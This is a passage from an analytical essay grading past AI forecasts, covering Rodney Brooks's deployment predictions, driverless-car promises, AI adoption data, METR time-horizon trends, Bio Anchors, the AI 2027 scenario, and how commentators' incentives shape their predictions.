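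The electric car prediction is a clearer case of slow deployment, because manufacturers were already selling the cars in 2018. Critics called Brooks a pessimist for saying that their share of US sales would not reach 30% before 2027. The share reached a record 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers hurried to claim an expiring tax credit, then fell. In Norway, which taxes purchases of petrol cars, 89% of new cars sold in 2024 were fully electric. Because the same technology spread at such different speeds in the two countries, knowing about taxes was more important for forecasting sales than knowing about batteries.

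Brooks's robot predictions, by contrast, were too optimistic, even though he knows the market well from co-founding a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. The obstacle has been invention rather than slow deployment, since laboratories have yet to build a machine that can climb the steps of an ordinary house or safely lift someone out of bed.

Brooks also missed a case of fast deployment. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he made his predictions, and 582 times by January 2026. The total grew about 38% a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology. Although he specializes in slow deployment, he says he did not foresee this exception.

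### His predictions about AI

The AI items are the weakest part of the list. Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. In January 2020 he thought this had not quite happened. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, he marked the prediction correct, citing an article in *The Economist* headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". But an article about a technology's limits doesn't say that its era is over, and deep learning was about to become far more important.

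In the same scorecard, Brooks dismissed GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had released in 2020. He compared it to a ouija board, in which people see what they wish to see, and wrote that its random rants would "not let it be part of any serious product". Less than two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on an improved version of GPT-3.

His own theory makes this mistake understandable. He correctly saw that GPT-3 wasn't reliable enough to sell, and concluded from this that it had little value as research. This reverses the inference made by the enthusiasts he criticises, who expect products to follow from research results. A reader commenting on the scorecard asked him to address how such models improve with size, and pointed out that GPT-3 could do arithmetic without being specifically trained for it.

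Brooks's prediction of a "next big thing" did better, though he had no idea it would be language models. In January 2021 he saw no real candidates, and in early 2023 he thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. But he had also said in 2018 that researchers would already have published papers about it, and Google researchers had published the key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, in 2017. He says he was predicting how fast new ideas come along. Such a prediction can succeed without identifying the idea, since any of several would have counted. The prediction would have been little help to someone deciding in 2021 whether to take GPT-3 seriously.

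Brooks's January 2024 warning of another AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest, was also a poor forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes him as telling readers to get their "thick coats" because one might be "just around the corner". He did say "may", but investment and use have both grown enormously since.

### What company leaders promised for driverless cars

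Brooks's forecasts look much better than those of the executives he was arguing with. He used a web page that had collected twenty predictions about driverless cars by car and technology companies up to March 2017. Twelve of the target dates had passed by January 2021 and eighteen by January 2026, when Brooks counted no successes, even late ones. His count may be harsher because he doesn't regard a car with remote helpers as fully autonomous.

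In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. In July 2020 he predicted full autonomy that year, and in December he predicted it for 2021. That same month Uber gave away its driverless car division, along with $400 million. General Motors' Cruise carried passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco, but in 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and the company was not fully open about the incident. GM suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

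These failures only partly support the view. Brooks had warned about deployment problems in 2017 and 2018, but by 2021 he thought the companies hadn't even reached them. Unusual situations on the road, and some fairly common ones, had stopped them first. So the executives were also wrong about what the cars could do.

Narayanan and Kapoor would describe this as a gap between capability and reliability. Suppose a self-driving car completes 99% of its trips without trouble. A journalist who takes five rides will probably see nothing go wrong, but a company that runs 100,000 trips a day will have 1,000 failures a day. Someone watching a demonstration can't tell this car from one that fails once in a million trips, though only the second could support a large business. In such cases, developers spend the long wait between demonstration and product on further invention, so it is misleading to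 call that period "deployment".

### Firms adopt slowly, people quickly

Recent figures for businesses fit the view fairly well. About a quarter of US firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, put the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit at 37%, no higher than before. Over roughly the same period the best FrontierMath score more than doubled, so capability raced ahead while the profit measure stood still. (McKinsey's figure would miss growth in the size of the effect at companies that already had one.)

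Individual use, by contrast, has grown quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion across all its products. Brooks allows software at least twenty years to scale, but OpenAI reached this number less than four years after launching ChatGPT. AI companies' revenue also exceeded expectations, reaching nearly double the median forecast at the end of 2025.

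The historical pattern may be changing as well. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* shows that electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households and telephones about six, but that later technologies have generally spread faster, though the time needed to reach the first 10% of households seems to have grown slightly. Epoch AI concludes that people have plausibly adopted AI faster than almost any earlier technology. It also cites data from Ramp, a corporate card company, suggesting that nearly 40% of US businesses were paying for AI. That is well above the later Census figure, probably because Ramp's customers are not typical firms.

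Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is not diffusion, since access to a chatbot is little evidence of how long people use it or for what. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, saying that those were curious early users and that the number had grown only to 200 million a year later.

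Later growth has weakened that last point. Weekly ChatGPT users rose from under 400 million to nearly 800 million during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. The point about thinking models also counts partly against this view. Use of these models rose sharply once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think, which suggests that earlier use was low largely because few people opened the menu to select them, not because habits change slowly. The argument about hours of use is stronger, because a billion people who each ask a few questions a week won't lead many firms to reorganise.

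When a reader suggested that generative AI might compress the old cycles of twenty to fifty years into ten, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made about every technology in his essay. He attributed the mistake to a wish to live at a special moment. The blogger oliviahelens makes the reverse accusation in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Neither claim about motives helps anyone estimate how fast AI will spread.

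Without the psychology, Brooks's reply is an appeal to base rates, which is a good argument when the new case resembles the old ones. ChatGPT doesn't much resemble Unix or electricity. Its users already had phones, internet connections and a habit of typing questions into a box, so most of the conditions for mass use existed before the product did. A hospital that wants AI to make diagnoses still has to deal with liability, medical records, regulators and its own doctors. A forecaster who counts the missing conditions would expect chatbots to spread quickly and AI diagnosis to spread slowly, while one who applies a fixed twenty-year rule would be wrong about chatbots.

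Counting missing conditions doesn't help predict how capable the systems will become. Brooks describes the years after a breakthrough as a gold rush in which researchers make tweaks to "essentially the same idea". Williams recounts that a Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That model and GPT-3 are both large language models, so on Brooks's account everything between them was tweaking. A forecaster in 2021 could not have used his four time scales to predict how capable the tweaks could make the systems.

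## Third view: capability follows steady trends that people misread

On the third view, people can forecast AI capability without knowing which improvements will produce it. Nobody in 2021 could have listed the improvements that would lead from GPT-3 to a system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem, but many small improvements can add up to a steady trend even if each one is a surprise. Similarly, an insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Forecasters who measured the trend on a suitable scale could see large gains coming, while people who judged each model by what it could do at the time saw years of failure and then a jump.

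A single product gets no such averaging, because one missing condition can sink it.

### Many routes to the same ability

An ability is more likely to arrive if there are several routes to it. If three approaches each have an independent 30% chance of working within five years, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Product forecasts usually specify the route as well as the result. Someone who predicts that a particular company will sell a household robot by 2028 is wrong if only a rival does.

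The 66% figure depends heavily on the three approaches succeeding or failing independently. Suppose all three need computing power to become much cheaper, which has a 50% chance of happening, and each then has an independent 60% chance of working. Each approach still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or 47%. Adding more approaches that also need cheaper computing power could never raise that chance above 50%.

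AI research has advanced by several routes at once. In March 2025 Todd named four sources of progress that he expected to keep working through 2028: training larger models on more text, reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers), letting models think for longer, and building software that lets them act as agents. All four were still working in October 2026. They can also partly substitute for one another. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They are very unsure about this, but if they are right, capability kept rising while growth in the largest training runs paused for a year. However, the routes are far from independent, because they all use the same chips and the same investors' money.

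### How steady progress produces a jump

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model that solves 2% of a benchmark's tasks has odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.02. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Each doubling of the odds adds about 0.69 to the log-odds. If the odds double every six months, the log-odds rise in a straight line, but the percentage score does not.

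| Half-years since the first test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds double each time | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 72% |
| Straight line from the first two scores | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% |

After a year the two forecasts differ by only two percentage points, and a sceptic can fairly call the model useless. Two and a half years later they differ by 56 points, although progress did not speed up in between. Someone who saw the 8% score and did not look again for two years would find a model that succeeds more often than it fails, and would naturally assume there had been a breakthrough. Todd made a milder version of this mistake by not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

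Tasks with many steps show why scores might behave like this. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a model must get every one right. If it makes a mistake on 4% of steps, it finishes the job 2% of the time. Halving the error rate to 2% raises that to 13%, and further halvings give 37%, 61% and 78%. An engineer who tracks errors per step sees a steady decline, but a customer who needs the whole job done sees almost no progress until the product starts to work.

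Real benchmarks are less regular than the table. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the best model's odds of solving a problem about 15-fold within a month at the end of 2024. The odds then only doubled during 2025, and rose about 23-fold in the first nine months of 2026. Progress on this benchmark is uneven even when measured in log-odds, which remove the distortion caused by limiting scores to between 0% and 100%.

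Scores can also stall near the top. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, was 72% in the spring of 2025. A detailed forecast published that April predicted it would reach 85% by mid-year, but it reached only 74.5%. The log-odds formula assumes a perfect score is possible, but if a tenth of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, the score can't pass 90% however good the models become.

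Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to the idea of a steady trend in capability. Calling progress steady requires a scale on which every step is an equal improvement, as every degree Celsius is an equal rise in temperature, and no such scale exists for AI. A higher benchmark score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but a small rise in score might reflect a huge or trivial gain in ability. Someone who chooses a scale after seeing the results can make almost any rising curve look straight.

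This is a good objection to claims about how much AI has improved, but it matters less for forecasting. Forecasters can choose a scale in advance and check whether it keeps predicting later results, whatever its units mean.

### METR time horizons

The METR time horizon is the best-known attempt at such a scale. METR first pays skilled people to do a set of software and research tasks and records how long they take. It then has each AI model attempt every task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. In terms of log-odds the curve is a straight line:

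ln(p / (1 − p)) = b(log₂ H − log₂ t).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the METR time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the right-hand side is zero and the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the shorter task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

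The formula is simplest if *b* is ln 2, because the odds are then *H* divided by *t*. A model with a METR time horizon of one hour would succeed on a third of two-hour tasks, 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 2% of 49-hour tasks. Each doubling of the METR time horizon would double the odds of success on every task. If the horizon doubled every six months, the table above would then describe progress on the 49-hour tasks.

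It has doubled faster than that, about every 3.6 months according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November. The best public model had a METR time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

By March 2025, METR had found that AI time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace of about four months in 2024 (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). A forecaster starting from a time horizon of one hour could have made very different forecasts for twenty months later, depending on how they interpreted that record.

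| Assumption in March 2025 | Implied METR time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| It grows by the same number of minutes each month | 2.4 hours |
| It doubles every seven months | 7 hours |
| It doubles every four months | 32 hours |
| METR's measurement | Up to 27 hours |

The first row assumes that the METR time horizon had risen from 30 minutes to 60 in the previous seven months. The recent trend gave a very accurate forecast. The forecast from the long-run trend was too low by a factor of nearly four, though still better than a straight-line forecast.

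At the time, it was unclear whether the recent trend was the right one to choose. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought there were fairly good arguments for much faster progress that year, perhaps enough to reach eight hours by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, but that didn't happen. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* forecast that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

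### Changing the tasks

METR had to change its tasks because they were becoming too easy for models. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A January 2026 version added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, but it soon became too easy as well.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that soon looked too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the METR time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The best model measured by then had a time horizon of about five hours. A few weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.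 In March Cotra concluded that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

METR's November figure of up to 27 hours makes her January forecast look accurate and her March correction look hasty, but METR got that figure from harder tasks, and nobody knows what figure the old tasks would have given.

Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. As models improve, METR must therefore either pay far more for human timings or base each estimate on fewer of them.

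Two re-analyses from late 2026 suggest that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if METR happened to hire more skilled people to time the harder tasks, but he lacked the data to check this.

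Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the doublings since then have probably been harder than the ones just before. If so, METR's chart understates how much progress has sped up.

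Even if a trend holds perfectly, forecasters must judge how far it has to go to reach the capability they are forecasting. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the METR time horizon to forecast an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the task length such a system would need to handle, with 80% reliability, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that judgement alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier.

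### What the tasks stand for

People often use METR's chart as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the human workforce, a practice that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes. The chart supports that conclusion only if progress on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check, which makes them ideal for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

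METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In METR's earlier comparison of fields, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

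Naam (2026) argues this point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use by their own staff. An extrapolation of METR's measure to the start of September 2026 implied that the best model could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure is about 12 minutes. He also found that the internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

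The extrapolation accounts for part of this gap, since METR's own November measurement of about 27 hours was only at a 50% success rate. Naam also discusses the objection that some requests at work may be impossible for anyone, and a few of those make an 80% success rate very hard to reach. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated a much smaller gap. It found that the tasks models can manage on randomly chosen work inside AI companies are a half to a third as long as those they can manage on METR's set. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it estimated a length about 20 times METR's figure, although its author had expected four times.

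So a forecaster who extended METR's trend perfectly could still have been far too optimistic about office work and far too pessimistic about large, well-specified programs. That would explain why some people who foresaw the rise in capability were wrong about products, since the trend they forecast doesn't measure what customers buy.

### Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has used exponential trends to make forecasts for decades. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he argued that the computing power a dollar could buy had grown exponentially through five technologies, from the mechanical counters of the 1890 US census to the integrated circuit. The many-routes argument applies to this hardware trend, because engineers moved to another technology when one reached its limits.

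From this trend Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine by text and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported five-minute tests in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet on the question with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires much longer interviews, but Kurzweil's date looks good, and if anything too late.

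Kurzweil's product forecasts from the same book did much worse. He expected that by 2009 people would dictate most of their text to computers and that telephones would commonly translate speech between languages. He marked 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 (86%) as correct or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the predictions, they rated about 42% of those for 2009 as true or weakly true and judged more than half of those for 2019 false.

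Kurzweil therefore fits the pattern of someone who foresaw a jump and misjudged products. But his record is weak evidence for forecasting from trends, because his famous success is a single date, and his trend in computing power wasn't enough to predict when a machine could hold a conversation. He also had to guess how much computing power conversation requires and how soon someone would write the software.

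### Bio Anchors

Cotra tried to make those guesses explicit in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy. Her model, known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using biological comparisons such as the amount of computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. To forecast when someone could afford that much computation, she extended trends in its price, in spending on the largest training runs and in algorithmic progress, which is the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result. Her median date was around 2050.

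That date now looks much too late. When people reviewed the model in 2026, its assumption about algorithmic progress stood out as wrong, although the biological comparisons were stranger and had drawn most of the criticism. In 2020 Cotra had only one study to rely on, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that the halving time for language models was about eight months.

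Over six years, a halving time of two and a half years reduces the compute needed for training by a factor of about 5. A halving time of 16 months reduces it by a factor of 23, and one of eight months by a factor of about 500. Rounding the number up instead of down would not have made the forecast accurate, because the only trend available came from image recognition and was too slow for the systems that mattered.

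Some readers suspect that Cotra settled on an answer in the 2050s because it sounded respectable. They think that if her figure for algorithmic progress had been right, she would have adjusted something else until the answer sounded respectable again. They point out that in 2022 she moved her dates earlier, when opinion around her was moving the same way, and that she attributed the change mainly to further thought and discussion. But her other inputs were more or less right, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that she adjusted the model to reach a chosen date. The suspicion is also nearly impossible to test, because any model with several uncertain inputs could be adjusted in this way.

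### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo used trends more loosely in "What 2026 Looks Like", the 2021 essay whose technical predictions Narayanan and Kapoor praised. He wrote a story of the next five years, working out each year from the one before. Over a year before ChatGPT, he described a craze for chatbots built on large language models, followed by companies linking models together to carry out longer jobs. He sometimes expected progress to come later than it did. For example, he expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022.

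The social predictions he got wrong gave a large role to AI propaganda and censorship, which he expected to divide the internet into hostile ideological zones. He could base his technical predictions on measured relationships between model size and performance, but he had no comparable measurements of how easily propaganda changes people's minds, so he had to rely on a plausible story.

### AI 2027

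Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI in the meantime, returned to the format with four co-authors in April 2025. Their scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes how AI might automate its own research and become superhuman during 2027. They drew on trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback, and included many numbers so that people could check them. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later because they thought long delays were possible.

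Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in February 2026 and found that measured progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%. For example, if the scenario has a score reaching a given level six months after publication and it really takes eight, the pace is 6/8, or 75%. OpenAI's valuation rose at only roughly a third of the predicted pace. The scenario had it going from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication, but it took until about October.

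The overall figure depends on how one combines the separate multipliers. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred combining them by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Even for the METR time horizon alone, the result depends on the baseline. Progress was 104% of the pace in the authors' central model, but 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, because the graph contained an error.

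Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later regraded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put the pace at 70% to 90% as of August. Some of the apparent improvement may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the slow result on SWE-bench Verified. They count the early 2026 section, on the automation of coding, as a success. The mid-2026 section did badly, because China has not merged its AI projects into a single national effort and the leading American companies have not made themselves secure against criminal gangs and insiders.

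*AI 2027* forecast products and revenue better than people usually expect of capability forecasters. It correctly described the assistants of mid-2025 as impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and little used. It predicted that OpenAI would be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's figures. The scenario therefore overestimated progress on benchmarks and underestimated revenue, the opposite of what we would expect from someone who confuses invention with deployment.

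If progress is slower than the scenario predicted, its dates can easily be recalculated. At 75% of the predicted pace, an event placed 21 months after publication, in January 2027, would take 28 months and happen in August 2027. This assumes a constant pace, although in the scenario AI speeds up AI research.

That assumption failed within three months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimated that Anthropic's progress was running at about twice its earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution to its own progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*.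 In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

The forecasters had also disagreed widely in August. Using the same model, Kokotajlo gave a median date of November 2027 for an automated coder, Brendan Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030. After METR's assessment, all of them expected AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate that did most to change the forecasters' minds.

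## Fourth view: commentators predict for their audience

People who extend trends or write scenarios mostly want to be right, but many of the most widely quoted predictions about AI come from people with other concerns. A chief executive needs investors, a journalist needs readers, and a famous critic needs to keep up a reputation for criticism. On the fourth view, these incentives explain why product and capability forecasts differ in accuracy. Career sceptics are usually right about products, because most new products disappoint, but they also dismiss the occasional large jump in capability. Career enthusiasts predict that every product will succeed and every jump will happen, and they are right mainly about the jumps.

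### When a bold forecast pays

Suppose a commentator thinks a striking prediction has probability *q* of coming true. She gains *R* in fame and income if it does and loses *C* if it doesn't. On average she benefits from making it whenever qR is greater than (1 − q)C, which means whenever

q > C / (R + C).

If a correct prediction helps a commentator nine times as much as a wrong one hurts her, she benefits on average from making any prediction with a better than 10% chance of being right. She could be wrong almost nine times in ten and still have a successful career. Paying her by Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities, would remove the temptation to make unlikely predictions, but few commentators give probabilities.

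A sceptic risks even less. If he writes that AI is nowhere near doing something and gives no date, readers have no set day on which to check the claim.

An executive's prediction can help a company raise money before the deadline, and the company keeps the money even if the prediction fails. According to an AFP report in Fortune (March 2025), predictions of human-level AI helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and many researchers regarded them as marketing.

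### Thirty years of one newspaper

If journalists write what readers want, their coverage of AI might stay optimistic or pessimistic regardless of how the technology progresses. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016, found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI, and paid three people to rate each paragraph for optimism about AI's future. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period.

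The amount of coverage varied much more than its mood. It fell after the AI industry slumped in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. According to Fast's summary for general readers on HackerNoon, *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, the share of *Times* articles that discussed AI was more than four times as high in 2016 as in 2009.

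This lean towards optimism doesn't prove that the newspaper was credulous, because fear that machines will escape human control counts as pessimism here. Someone with that fear may think more highly of AI's abilities than an optimist who expects better medical diagnoses. The share of AI articles that raised this fear more than tripled after the 1980s. The share expressing concern about slow progress is a better measure of doubt about capability. It peaked in 1988, after the slump had begun, which suggests that reporters reacted to the field's successes and setbacks rather than anticipating them. Fast and Horvitz didn't check whether any of the predictions in these articles came true, so the evidence on accuracy has to come from individual stories.

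### Credulous reporting

In July 1958 the *Times* described the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing at Cornell. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes one headline, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The machine had 400 light sensors and learned to sort simple images. According to Popular Science's *From the archives*, Rosenblatt claimed it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their own existence.

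Rosenblatt (1961) later blamed the popular press for much of other scientists' hostility to his work, comparing the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". One Oklahoma newspaper had called the perceptron a Frankenstein monster. But Rosenblatt (1958) had himself introduced it in his laboratory's magazine as a machine that responds "like the human mind". He told readers that they were about to witness the birth of a machine that could identify its surroundings without human training. The reporters repeated his exaggerations and added some of their own. Rosenblatt was right that networks of simple units could learn to see, and today's AI systems descend from that idea, but such networks took about half a century to do it well.

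News coverage of chatbots followed a similar course in 2016. Facebook opened Messenger to chatbots that April, and many technology journalists predicted that people would soon use them instead of apps. Most of the bots followed scripts and failed when a user strayed from them, and Facebook closed its own assistant, M, in early 2018. The journalists were right that people would like to get things done by typing ordinary sentences to a computer, but wrong about which technology would make that possible, and ChatGPT did not appear until the end of 2022.

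IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2013 article about a research project at the Cleveland Clinic in which Watson would help doctors make diagnoses. The article accurately reported what IBM was trying to do, but winning a quiz turned out to be poor evidence that the system could help treat patients. A large cancer hospital in Texas shelved its own Watson project after spending about $62 million, and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business.

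The best-known failed prediction about AI in medicine came from a scientist, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks this as a miss. The number of radiologists in the US grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage.

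Hinton made a capability forecast and drew career advice from it. The Ledger's test, whether demand for radiologists had fallen by about 2021, measures adoption. It shows that the advice was bad, because a student who followed it would have missed out on a profession short of staff. But the number of radiologists can rise even if the software is excellent, so the test doesn't show how well software could read a scan in 2021. Hinton's mistake looks more like confusing invention with deployment, as the second view describes, than like playing to an audience.

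### Dismissals

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, is probably the best-known critic of deep learning. In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that making neural networks larger would not make them reliable or give them real understanding, and that researchers should combine them with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

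Marcus was right about reliability. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) still lists making things up among the faults of AI systems, more than four years after his 2022 essay. But progress did not stop, as that essay's title suggested it would. GPT-4 arrived a year later and was far more capable than the models he had criticised. He can fairly reply that some later systems have followed his advice, for instance by checking proofs with Lean, a program that applies the rules of logic. Even so, a reader in 2022 who took the title as a forecast would have expected much less progress than there was.

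In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading companies were getting smaller gains from training ever larger models. The reports were accurate, and GPT-4.5, which came out three months later after an enormous training run, was only a modest improvement. But many readers concluded that AI progress as a whole was slowing, just before o3 scored far higher than earlier models on FrontierMath in December. Another source of progress, letting models think for longer, was just starting to work, and Reuters had even mentioned it in its report.

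In February, Marcus (2025) took up the theme in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. He wrote that companies had invested about half a trillion dollars on the premise that scaling would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and that "pure scaling" had failed to do so. This was true, but it was nearly useless as a forecast because it covered only "pure" scaling. Companies were already combining larger models with reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

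OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people were disappointed. Later that month Fortune (2025) counted the disappointment among several signs of a possible bubble. Another was that spending on data centres had contributed as much to US growth in the first half of the year as consumer spending had. The critics were right that GPT-5 fell short of what its name and its maker had led people to expect. But METR estimated at the time that GPT-5 had a METR time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, up from about one hour in March. Growth at that pace matches a doubling time of roughly four months, so the product that seemed to show progress stalling was in fact on the faster trend. AI companies' revenue was also soaring. (Investors may still have paid too much, because a bubble depends on prices as well as on growth.)

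The clearest wrong dismissals came from mathematics. The same August, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematics professor described the AI results at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, as an "unusual sideshow". The professor fairly pointed out that such problems are very different from research, but within a year an AI model had settled a research problem dating from 1939, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*.

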